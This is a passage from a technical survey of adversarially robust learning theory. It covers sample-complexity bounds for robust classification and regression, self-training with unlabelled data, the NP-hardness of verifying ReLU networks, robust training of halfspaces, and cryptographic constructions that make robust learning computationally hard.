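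In robust regression the label y is a number, and the loss is the largest error over the perturbations, such as the maximum of |h(z) − y| over z in U(x). In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (2022), Attias and Hanneke asked which classes are learnable for arbitrary perturbation sets.

Attias and Hanneke proved that a class is robustly learnable, in both the realizable and agnostic settings, if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. This dimension adapts the VC dimension to numerical predictions. A class fat-shatters a set of inputs at scale s if each input can be assigned a reference value such that, for every way of labeling the inputs "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least s above the reference value at each input labeled "above" and at least s below it at each input labeled "below". Without the scale, tiny differences between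 functions would give many classes infinite dimension.

Combining predictors helps here for the same reason as in classification. Suppose the correct value is 10, and three functions each predict 13 at a different perturbation and 10 everywhere else. Each has a worst-case error of 3. Their average has a worst-case error of 1, and their median, the counterpart of a majority vote, has a worst-case error of 0. A convex class contains every average of its members, so averaging keeps the learner within the class. Attias and Hanneke showed that convex classes are properly learnable, whereas some other classes require an improper learner.

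Their proof compresses the sample, as the 2019 proof for classification did, and the bounds again involve a dual dimension. The 2026 bagging theorems cover only binary labels, so they do not remove the dual dimension from the regression bounds.

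## Sample sizes for particular data distributions and the use of unlabelled data

The general bound of order d/ε covers the hardest data distribution for a class. On easier distributions, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple model with two Gaussian clouds of points. The extra examples in that model do not need labels, which led researchers to train robust classifiers on unlabelled images.

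### Two Gaussian clouds

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + σg,

where μ is an unknown vector of length √p and g consists of p independent standard normal numbers. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get w = (1/m) Σ y_i x_i, and predicts the sign of w·x.

On a new example, the margin y(w·x) has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the ordinary error is Φ(−w·μ/(σ‖w‖)). After a single training example, w is μ plus noise of size σ in every coordinate. The noise mostly cancels in the sum w·μ, which is about p, while ‖w‖ is about √(p(1 + σ²)). The error is therefore about

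Φ( −√p / (σ√(1 + σ²)) ).

If σ² is at most a small enough multiple of √p, training on one example gives an error below 1% in any number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has p = 3,072 values, so √p is about 55, and one example gives an error of about 1% when σ = 4.8.

An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to r can lower the margin by r‖w‖₁, and the noise in w does not cancel in ‖w‖₁ because it is a sum of absolute values. Suppose every entry of μ is +1 or −1. After one example, the entries of w have an average absolute value of 3.9 but contribute an average of only 1 each to w·μ. An adversary with r = 1/4 therefore removes nearly all of the average margin, although r is only about a twentieth of the noise in a coordinate. The classifier w = μ would have almost no robust error at this radius. The table gives approximate average errors from the same calculation.

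| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error at r = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 48% |
| 2 | below 0.1% | 17% |
| 3 | below 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 | below 0.1% | 0.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues showed that this learner needs on the order of r²√p examples for a robust error of 1% when r is between ¼p^(−1/4) and 1/4. When r is below ¼p^(−1/4), which is 0.034 for p = 3,072, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

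### Why no learner can do much better

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. The proof draws μ at random from a standard normal distribution and has three steps.

1. After m examples, the best estimate of μ is z = (m/(σ² + m))·w, and the remaining uncertainty about μ is a Gaussian centred at z.
2. Given the training data, a new positive example therefore has a Gaussian distribution centred at z, and a new negative example has one centred at −z with the same spread.
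3. If no entry of z exceeds r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from every positive example and add z to every negative one. Both kinds then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The entries of z have standard deviation √(m/(σ² + m)), and the largest of the p entries is about √(2 ln p) times that. The attack therefore stays within the radius r until m reaches about r²σ²/(2 ln p). With σ² of order √p, robust learning needs at least order r²√p/log p examples. The attack uses one perturbation per class that works against every classifier, similar to how attacks on one neural network often transfer to another.

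For p = 3,072, √p is about 55 and √p/ln p is about 7. Ignoring constants and the factor r², robust learning therefore needs between 7 and 55 examples where ordinary learning needs one. But the constants matter at this size. With r = 1/4 and σ chosen so that one example gives 1% ordinary error, the exact form of the lower bound does not rule out robust learning from one example until p reaches about 800,000. The figure of five examples for p = 3,072 is for the averaging learner, and the theorem does not rule out a learner that needs fewer.

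### How this fits with the general bound

Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robustness does not, in general, increase the number of examples needed. They contrast this with the result of Schmidt and colleagues, but the two results compare different things. Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension p, so the general bound for a robust error of 1% is of order p/0.01, or about 300,000 examples for CIFAR-sized inputs, again ignoring constants. Robust learning in the Gaussian model needs far fewer examples, at most about 55.

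The gap appears because classification without an adversary is unusually easy on this distribution. After one example, w points about 78 degrees away from μ, yet it classifies 99% of new inputs correctly because weak evidence from 3,072 coordinates adds up. A box adversary exploits the errors in the individual weights, so robust accuracy requires a better estimate of μ.

On a hard distribution, learning takes many samples even without an adversary. Suppose the data consist of p inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate in a different position. A linear classifier can label them in any combination, so the label of one gives no information about the others, and the learner has to see most of them. The general theorem compares worst cases like this one.

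### Other distributions and other perturbations

The gap between the sample sizes for ordinary and robust learning depends on details of the distribution that barely affect ordinary learning. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of x is −1 or +1 and equals yμ_i with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order p^(−1/4). One example again gives an ordinary error of 1%. Linear classifiers still need order r²p/log p examples for robust accuracy, and none is robust once r exceeds 3τ. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes any perturbation with r below 1, so it needs only one example for robust accuracy.

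MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. At r = 0.1, the layer made an ordinarily trained network nearly as robust as the best published ones at the time. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are spread over the whole range.

The shape of the perturbation set matters too. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) studied Euclidean perturbations of inputs from a broad family of bell-shaped distributions with variance 1 in every direction. They define a classifier's boundary volume as the probability that an input lies within distance r of a differently labelled point. For a halfspace, this is proportional to r in any number of dimensions. With Gaussian inputs it is at most 0.8r, because only inputs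 in a slab of width 2r around the boundary count. The standard efficient method for learning halfspaces from noisy labels returns a polynomial classifier whose boundary volume can be large even for tiny r. Their algorithm limits how much the polynomial changes under random noise and then smooths it locally, which reduces the boundary volume to order r + ε. This is consistent with the results of Schmidt and colleagues, because a box of radius 1/4 in 3,072 dimensions has corners at Euclidean distance 14 from its centre.

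### Accuracy that more data cannot recover

The Gaussian gap closes with enough examples because the classifier w = μ minimizes both standard and robust error. On other Gaussian mixtures, different classifiers minimize the two errors. Suppose σ = 1, the first entry of μ is 1, and another 100 entries are 0.2 each. With r = 0.3, the adversary can reverse the sign of the average value of each of these 100 coordinates, so the best robust linear classifier uses only the first coordinate.

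| Weights | Ordinary error | Robust error at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 coordinates, w = μ | 1.3% | 72% |
| First coordinate only | 15.9% | 24% |

More data cannot remove this conflict, because both rows already assume that μ is known exactly. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a 2023 result that unequal class sizes alone can prevent a classifier from minimizing both errors. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a similar loss of ordinary accuracy in simplified versions of the networks behind language models, which receive labelled examples as part of their input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training leaves this accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible, except in one special case.

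### Self-training with unlabelled data

In the Gaussian model, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is right 99% of the time on unperturbed inputs. That classifier can then label the additional examples needed to train a robust one. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
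2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust classifier on the pseudo-labelled inputs, together with the original examples when the classifier is a neural network.

Let m₀ be the number of labelled examples with which the averaging learner reaches an ordinary error of at most 1/3, which corresponds to σ² = √(m₀p). Reaching a robust error of 0.1% with labelled examples alone takes 4r²√(m₀p) of them. Carmon and colleagues proved that m₀ labelled and 288r²√(m₀p) unlabelled examples suffice for the same robust error. This theorem, too, requires r²√(p/m₀) to exceed a constant. Using unlabelled data thus increases the total number of inputs by a constant factor but reduces the number of labels to the m₀ that suffice for ordinary learning.

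The wrong pseudo-labels do little harm because they mostly shorten the average, and a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, they cancel half of the correct ones, and the μ component of the average shrinks to a third of its length. The remaining noise shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The pseudo-labels also tilt the average slightly towards the first classifier, but only by a small amount in high dimensions. In the example with σ = 4.8, one labelled and ten unlabelled examples give an average robust error well below 1%.

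Unlabelled data are less useful when some of them come from an irrelevant source. If only a share α of the inputs comes from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise, the algorithm needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and so 1/α² times as many inputs in total. For example, it needs four times as much data when half the inputs are irrelevant.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select 500,000 suitable images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. An ordinary network labelled them, and a second network trained on these and CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images with the TRADES loss. The table gives each network's accuracy at a radius of 8/255 under the strongest attack that Carmon and colleagues ran or found reported for it.

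| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training, same images | 96.4% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The extra images improved both standard and robust accuracy, but without robust training they gave no robustness. To measure how much the labels contributed, Carmon and colleagues removed them from 531,000 additional images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Robust self-training still raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 labelled images alone, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The conditions in these experiments suited self-training, because the additional images closely resembled the labelled ones and the ordinary classifiers were already accurate.

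The CIFAR-10 figures predate AutoAttack, a stronger test, and were surpassed long ago. Networks trained on generated images have since reached more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that robust self-training also lowers both ordinary and robust error in a regression problem. Later work has tried to make training on so many images more efficient. For example, *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) aims to select a smaller set of unlabelled data.

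### How many labels a robust learner needs

The theorem of Carmon and colleagues covers one distribution. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) asked how many labels are necessary for an arbitrary distribution when unlabelled inputs are plentiful. In the realizable setting, this number depends on a dimension VC_U, the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for every way of labelling them, some classifier in H gives each input's label to its whole perturbation set. This is a stricter condition than labelling the inputs alone in every possible way, so VC_U is never larger than d, and it can be 0 when d is infinite.

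An extreme case uses N of the three-point groups from the class that defeats local learners, where H fixes opposite labels for the first two points and allows every labelling of the third points. The adversary can now move either of the first two points to the third, and the third to either of them. In the realizable setting, the data in each group can include only one of the first two points, and the third should get that point's label. A learner needs order N inputs to find out which points occur. The labels give no extra information, because every classifier in H agrees on them. Here d = N and VC_U = 0.

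The general algorithm of Attias and colleagues resembles self-training.

1. Replace each classifier in H with a partial one, which is undefined at every input where the adversary can change its prediction. The partial classifiers have VC dimension VC_U.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with ordinary error at most ε/3.
3. Label the unlabelled inputs with h₁.
4. Run an agnostic robust learner for H on these pseudo-labelled inputs and return its output h₂.

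Some member of H has zero robust error under the true labels, so its robust error under the pseudo-labels is at most ε/3. The robust learner adds at most ε/3, and switching back to the true labels adds another ε/3, for a total of ε. The second step takes

O( (VC_U/ε)·log²(VC_U/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε )

labels, and no algorithm can manage with fewer than order VC_U/ε.

The number of unlabelled inputs equals the sample size of the robust learner in the fourth step. In 2022 this was of order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The agnostic learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri reduces it to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, because the best robust error on the pseudo-labelled data is at most ε/3. Attias and colleagues pointed out that even a simpler version, with about d/ε labels, improved exponentially on the best supervised bound of the time. The same progress has since lowered the supervised bound to about d/ε, so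 unlabelled data save labels in these bounds only when VC_U is smaller than d.

Tolerant learning compares the learner with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius. For this setting, Ashtiani and colleagues replace the fourth step with their simpler learner, so the output stays close to a member of H. A fully proper learner can still fail no matter how many unlabelled inputs it has, unless it is given the exact set of inputs that can occur.

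Labels are harder to save in the agnostic setting. With order VC_U/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm guarantees a robust error of 3R* + ε, where R* is the smallest robust error of any classifier in H. The classifier h₁ disagrees with the true labels on up to R* + ε/3 of the inputs. This raises the best robust error on the pseudo-labelled data to as much as 2R* + ε/3, and adds up to another R* + ε/3 when error is measured against the true labels. Once R* reaches 1/6, the guarantee is no better than that of always predicting the more common label. Attias and colleagues proved that for some classes a learner with only order VC_U labels cannot guarantee a robust error below about 1.5R*. The best achievable factor, between 1.5 and 3, is unknown. Reaching R* + ε takes at least as many labels as the known lower bound for supervised learning, even if the learner knows the full input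 distribution.

### Test inputs that arrive in a batch

In transductive learning, the learner also receives the unlabelled test inputs before it has to label them, for example when it processes a day's scans together. In the model in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), the learner receives m labelled training examples and m test inputs. The adversary may perturb the inputs of both sets but not the training labels.

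Let U⁻¹(z) be the set of clean inputs that the adversary could have turned into the perturbed input z. The learner picks any h in H that satisfies two conditions.

- For every training example (z, y), h predicts y throughout U⁻¹(z).
- For every test input z, h gives a single label to z and all of U⁻¹(z).

The clean version of each test input lies in U⁻¹(z), so h gives it the same label as z. The perturbations therefore cannot cause any additional errors, and ordinary learning theory bounds the share of wrong labels by

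(d·log(2m) + log(1/δ)) / m.

The learner needs an h that meets both conditions, which requires a stronger form of realizability. If U(x) is a ball of radius r around the clean input x, then U⁻¹(z) is a ball of radius r around z, and for z in U(x) this second ball can reach up to 2r from x. So the guarantee assumes that some member of H has zero robust error at radius 2r. If none does, the error is at most twice the best robust error at radius 2r, plus a term of order √((d + log(1/δ))/m).

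In ordinary learning, a transductive method can be turned into a classifier by placing each new input in a batch with some of the training inputs. This conversion fails against an adversary. The batch guarantee limits how many inputs the adversary can cause the learner to misclassify at the same time. Each input might still have a perturbation that succeeds when the others are unperturbed, because the learner can choose a different hypothesis h for every perturbation of the batch.

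In 2021 the linear dependence on d was an exponential improvement over the best bound for robust classifiers. Bagging now achieves the same dependence without the doubled radius or the batch. The transductive method still has the advantages of choosing a single member of H and tolerating perturbed training inputs. Montasser and colleagues suggest a practical version that uses adversarial training to simultaneously fit the labelled images robustly and keep predictions stable around the test images.

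### Conjunctions under the exact definition

All these results require a classifier to give a perturbed input the label of the original input. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, random examples can be almost useless even on a uniform distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this for monotone conjunctions on strings of p bits, where the adversary may flip up to b bits. A monotone conjunction gives a string label 1 when certain bits are all 1, and the learner has to find out which bits.

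Suppose the target is one of two conjunctions, each requiring 2b bits, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies a given one of them with probability 2^(−2b). With probability at least 1/2, no string in a sample of 2^(2b)/4 satisfies either conjunction. All labels are then 0, and the sample contains no information about which conjunction is the target.

An adversary can easily make the two conjunctions disagree. About half of all strings have a 1 in at least b of the 2b positions that the second conjunction requires, and nearly all of these fail the first. Flipping at most b zeros in those positions satisfies the second conjunction but not the first. The exact robust error of one conjunction against the other is therefore about 1/2, and a learner that cannot tell them apart has an expected error of at least about 1/8. This is still the case with 262,144 training examples when b =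 10, and with 275 billion when b = 20. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives a general lower bound of 2^(κb) examples for every κ below 2 and large enough p.

A number of examples polynomial in p is enough if the adversary's budget b grows no faster than log p. This holds for the uniform distribution and for others in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. If b grows faster than log p, no polynomial number is enough. Short conjunctions are easy to learn because their positive examples appear in the sample, and long ones because an adversary with a small budget can rarely make a random string satisfy them. For instance, if a conjunction requires 100 bits to be 1 and b = 10, at least 90 of those bits must already be 1.

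Gourdeau and colleagues showed that, under the exact definition and with no restriction on the distribution, a class is learnable from polynomially many examples only if it contains a single function or two functions that differ on every input. This holds even when the adversary can flip only one bit. Monotone conjunctions become learnable, however, if the learner can ask for labels. The learner starts from the string of all ones, sets one bit at a time to 0 and asks for the label, which identifies the target exactly after p questions.

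Conjunctions are difficult because of how robust error is defined. With b = 10 and 20 required bits, the classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong on fewer than one in a million random strings. Its robust error under the constant definition is equally small, because the original label is almost always 0, so the problem needs no training data under that definition.

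## Computational limits of robust learning

The bounds on sample size allow the learner unlimited computation, including exact runs of RERM. An efficient learner must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Three tasks need separate treatment: finding a misclassified perturbation of one input, minimizing the robust training error over H, and learning a robust classifier of any kind. Proving that one of these is hard does not settle whether the others are, because a learner can avoid classifiers that are hard to check, and an improper learner can return a classifier outside H.

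### Finding a misclassified perturbation

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for networks of such units, deciding whether any input in a given box produces a given kind of output is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

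The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of making every clause of a logical formula true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". A condensed version of the encoding needs only one clean input, with 1/2 in every coordinate, and the radius r = 1/2. The adversary can then choose any x with coordinates between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Let the margin of the correct label be

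M(x) = Σ over clauses max(0, 1 − a − b − c) + Σ_j min(x_j, 1 − x_j) − 1/2.

Here a, b and c are the values of the three terms in the clause, where a variable has value x_j and its negation has value 1 − x_j. ReLU units can compute both sums because min(x, 1 − x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1).

If some assignment makes the formula true, both sums are zero at the corresponding corner of the box and the margin is −1/2. If no assignment does, the margin is at least 1/2 at every point x, because some clause is false at the corner nearest x. That clause's term in the first sum is at least 1 − a − b − c, where a, b and c are the distances of its three variables from their values at the corner. The second sum includes these distances, so the two sums add up to at least 1. The network therefore makes a robust error exactly when the formula has a solution.

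Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof. The encoding must exclude fractions, because setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every clause. The original test accepted all inputs from 0 to 1. The original proof also used the misclassified input as the solution to check, without showing that it has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive ReLU units. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a suitable input in polynomial time. If the number of ReLU units is bounded, trying every pattern takes polynomial time.

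The problem remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with one layer and one output. At the other extreme, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four units per layer. Such a network can still be complicated, because a layer that folds the interval in half doubles the number of straight pieces in the output, and 30 such layers produce about a billion. The paper also shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose smallest output is zero from one whose outputs are all large, so allowing small errors does not help.

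These theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks that encode logical puzzles. Trained networks may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units and thus about 2 × 10^90 possible activation patterns. Their tool still proved several safety properties, because its search could skip many of the units. However, success with 300 units is weak evidence about image classifiers, and current verifiers still run out of time on some problems.

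Finding a misclassified perturbation can be easy in practice, even though the problem is NP-hard in general. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack finds one for essentially every test image. The hard cases for an attacker are networks with few such perturbations. To certify robustness, a verifier has to prove that there are none.

### Exact robust training for halfspaces

A formula gives the worst perturbation for a halfspace and a box of perturbations. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, showed that an efficient exact attack makes RERM efficient for halfspaces, provided that some halfspace has zero robust training error. The weight vectors with zero robust training error form a convex set, because the margin at each perturbation is linear in the weights. The ellipsoid method can find a member of this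 set.

1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains solutions, and take its centre w as the candidate.
2. Attack w on every training example. If every attack fails, return w.
3. If an attack finds a perturbation z of an example with label y such that y(w·z) ≤ 0, discard every vector w′ with y(w′·z) ≤ 0. This removes at least half of the ellipsoid but no solutions.
4. Enclose what remains in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

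The number of rounds is of order p²b, where p is the number of coordinates and b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data. For CIFAR images p² is about 9.4 million, so a polynomial bound does not make the method fast. A box of radius r allows a simpler approach, a single linear program with unknowns w and u and the constraints

−u_i ≤ w_i ≤ u_i for every coordinate, and y(w·x) − r Σ u_i ≥ 1 for every training example.

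For other perturbation sets, the method needs a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a point z and either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane that separates z from U(x). For a box, the oracle only has to check whether any coordinate is out of range. A second use of the ellipsoid method turns the separation oracle into the attack in step 2. The set U(x) need not be convex, because a halfspace that correctly classifies every point in U(x) also correctly classifies every average of those points. An oracle for the convex hull is therefore enough, so the method can cover rotations and translations of an image if someone can build that oracle. Montasser and colleagues also proved that an efficient approximate separation oracle is necessary even for computing the robust loss of a halfspace.

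When U(x) is a ball of fixed radius, uniform convergence ensures that the resulting halfspace is robust on new data. For other classes, Montasser notes that bagging turns an efficient RERM procedure into an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting, as long as the number of calls also stays manageable.

The last layer of a network is also a halfspace, but it acts on features φ(x) that the earlier layers compute. With those layers fixed, the method would need a separation oracle for the convex hull of φ(U(x)), which is about as hard to build as an exact attack on the network. Quadratic features are much simpler, and classifiers given by the sign of a quadratic polynomial are efficiently learnable without an adversary. But Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result that RERM is intractable for these classifiers against a box adversary, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized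 algorithm.

### Halfspaces with wrong labels

If the best halfspace makes s robust errors on the training examples, the solutions form a union of convex sets instead of a single convex set. There is one set for each choice of s examples on which to allow errors. With 100 examples and s = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 choices.

Random label errors are manageable because independent flips rarely favour one particular wrong halfspace. Suppose some halfspace is robustly correct on the original labels, and each label is then flipped independently with the same probability η, below 1/2. Montasser and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that reaches robust error η + ε on the noisy data, for perturbations limited in any of the usual norms.

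In the agnostic setting, the wrong labels can follow any pattern, and learning halfspaces is intractable even without an adversary. A margin makes the problem easier, but the running time grows quickly as the margin shrinks. Montasser and colleagues cite a result that proper learning against Euclidean perturbations of radius γ takes time exponential in 1/γ. Halving γ squares a running time of the form c^(1/γ). *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result for other norms, and proves that the problem is harder for box perturbations than for perturbations limited in the s-norm with 2 ≤ s < ∞.

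These lower bounds apply to learners that must return a halfspace. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) left the exact complexity for improper learners open.

### When adversarial training reaches a low robust loss

For neural networks, theorems on minimizing the robust training loss concern gradient descent under special conditions. In 2019 Gao and colleagues studied very wide networks. In such a network, the weights hardly move during training, and the output is almost linear in the weights near their starting point. The loss on any one input is then almost convex in the weights. Each training step attacks the current network and updates it on the result, as in online learning, so a regret bound for convex losses gives

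average loss on the attacked inputs ≤ lowest robust training loss of any nearby weights + ε.

Gao and colleagues also proved that the lowest robust training loss is close to zero if the network is wide enough. The inequality holds for any attack, even a weak one, but it bounds only the loss against that attack. The required width is exponential in the input dimension, and the proof uses an activation function that practitioners do not use. In 2020 Yi Zhang and colleagues reduced the required width to a polynomial for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming the training inputs are far enough apart for the chosen perturbation radius. Neither result guarantees robustness on new data.

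Mianjy and Arora (2023) proved convergence for two-layer networks of any width, but they assumed that a linear classifier can separate the data. They also changed the PGD attack to maximize a loss that is a lower bound on the error count, instead of the usual upper bound, which allowed them to prove that the attack converges. When a halfspace can separate the perturbed data, the linear methods above already find a robust classifier, so the theorem helps explain gradient training but does not make a new kind of data learnable.

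In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li proved a guarantee for new data when inputs combine a few hidden features with noise. On these data, ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network produces a classifier that small perturbations can fool, while adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same radius. They also proved that neither linear classifiers nor the near-linear approximation used by Gao and colleagues can achieve this robustness on the same data. Proofs based on that approximation may therefore miss an important part of what adversarial training does. In 2024 Li and Li analysed another simple model, where inputs contain both robust and fragile features, and showed that adversarial training strengthens the learning of the robust ones. Both models are much simpler than photographs.

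### Tasks that are hard only for robust learners

A proof that robust learning itself is hard must rule out every efficient algorithm, whatever kind of classifier the algorithm returns. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task where ordinary learning is easy and few examples are enough to identify a robust classifier, but proved that robust learning is intractable for algorithms in the statistical-query model.

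A statistical-query algorithm submits a function and receives the function's average over each class, up to a small error, without access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples, and most other known learning algorithms fit it too.

In this task, the classes differ only in a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. As a simple illustration, let A take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and let B take the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal distribution, but every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. Bubeck and colleagues use slightly blurred distributions of this kind that have more values and match the normal distribution in many more moments.

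In each hidden direction, one class follows A and the other follows B. In all other directions, both classes follow the normal distribution. A classifier given the hidden directions can combine the evidence from all of them and withstand moderate perturbations. But an average over the data gives almost no information unless it is taken along directions close to the hidden ones, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions to try.

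Bubeck and colleagues then add a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small ρ for the other. An ordinary learner can read the label from this coordinate, but an adversary with a radius above ρ can erase that information. Robust learning now takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. A learner with unlimited time needs only on the order of p examples, because it can test every set of hidden directions.

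### A robust classifier behind a secret key

The result above leaves open whether an algorithm outside the statistical-query model could succeed. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, ruled out every polynomial-time algorithm for another task, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, observed that the robust classifier in this task is known to be efficient only when the adversary changes a constant number of bits. They removed this restriction with error-correcting codes.

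Their simplest construction starts with a secret key k of n bits. A pseudorandom function F_k assigns a bit to every n-bit string x. Anyone with the key can compute F_k quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin flips. An error-correcting code stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after an adversary has altered some of the bits. Each example uses a fresh random x.

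| Class | First bit | Encoded message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x, then F_k(x) |
| 1 | 1 | x, then the opposite of F_k(x) |

If x = 101 and F_k(x) = 1, the class 0 example is 0 followed by the code for 1011, and the class 1 example is 1 followed by the code for 1010. The task has all the required properties.

- **Ordinary learning is easy.** The first bit is the label.
- **An efficient robust classifier exists.** It ignores the first bit, decodes the message and compares the last bit with F_k(x). It can withstand changes to one eighth of all the bits.
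- **Few examples are enough.** With a 128-bit key, a learner that tries every key needs about 9,200 examples for a robust error of 1% with 95% confidence. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys to try.
- **No efficient learner can find a robust classifier.** An adversary sets the first bit to 0 in every example. Recovering the label then requires predicting F_k at a new x, and an efficient algorithm that did this better than by guessing would break the pseudorandom function.

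The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

Degwekar and colleagues also replace F_k with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. A robust classifier still exists, but none runs efficiently, so even unlimited training time would not produce a usable one.

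### How artificial these tasks are

The key construction uses cryptography to hide the robust evidence and adds a fragile bit that reveals the label. Natural data can also contain fragile evidence of the label. In the Gaussian mixture with 100 weak coordinates, for example, an ordinary classifier gains accuracy from evidence that an adversary can reverse. Photographs seem much less likely to contain robust evidence that efficient algorithms cannot find, since people easily recognize the objects in them.

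Degwekar and colleagues also give a task they consider more natural. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same words with every bit flipped. Given clean examples, a learner can work out the code by linear algebra and even generate new examples. If the adversary flips a small number of random bits, separating the classes becomes a version of learning parity with noise, a problem researchers already believed to be hard. Anyone who knows a hidden set of equations, each involving few bits, can still classify robustly and efficiently.

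Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an efficient robust classifier exists, no efficient algorithm can learn one, and a single efficient attacker defeats all learned classifiers. Applying this attacker to both classes produces two distributions that are statistically far apart, because the robust classifier separates them, but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from examples. Any such pair is enough to construct one-way functions. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification produced cryptography this way. They suggest that natural tasks may have efficient robust learners that nobody has discovered yet.

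That argument rests on plausibility, and the converse does not apply if each classifier needs its own attack. Results on CIFAR-10 also count against the most extreme form of hardness. In the constructed tasks, no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack, whereas the best CIFAR-10 network is about 75% accurate under AutoAttack. The remaining errors could still have a computational cause. Bubeck and colleagues called a hardness proof for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

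Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks where misclassified perturbations exist but no efficient attacker can find them. The classifier's robust error is still high under the usual definition, which allows the adversary unlimited computation.

### What a computer program can learn at all

Some problems remain impossible for a program even if it may take any finite amount of time rather than only polynomial time. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, asked which classes a program can learn robustly.

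Infinite perturbation sets can make even the robust loss impossible to compute. Let the inputs be pairs (i, t) of whole numbers, and let the adversary replace (i, 0) with (i, t) for any t. The classifier h gives (i, t) the label 1 if the i-th computer program stops after exactly t steps, and 0 otherwise. A computer can find any single label by running the program for t steps. But h is robust at (i, 0) with label 0 exactly when the i-th program never stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

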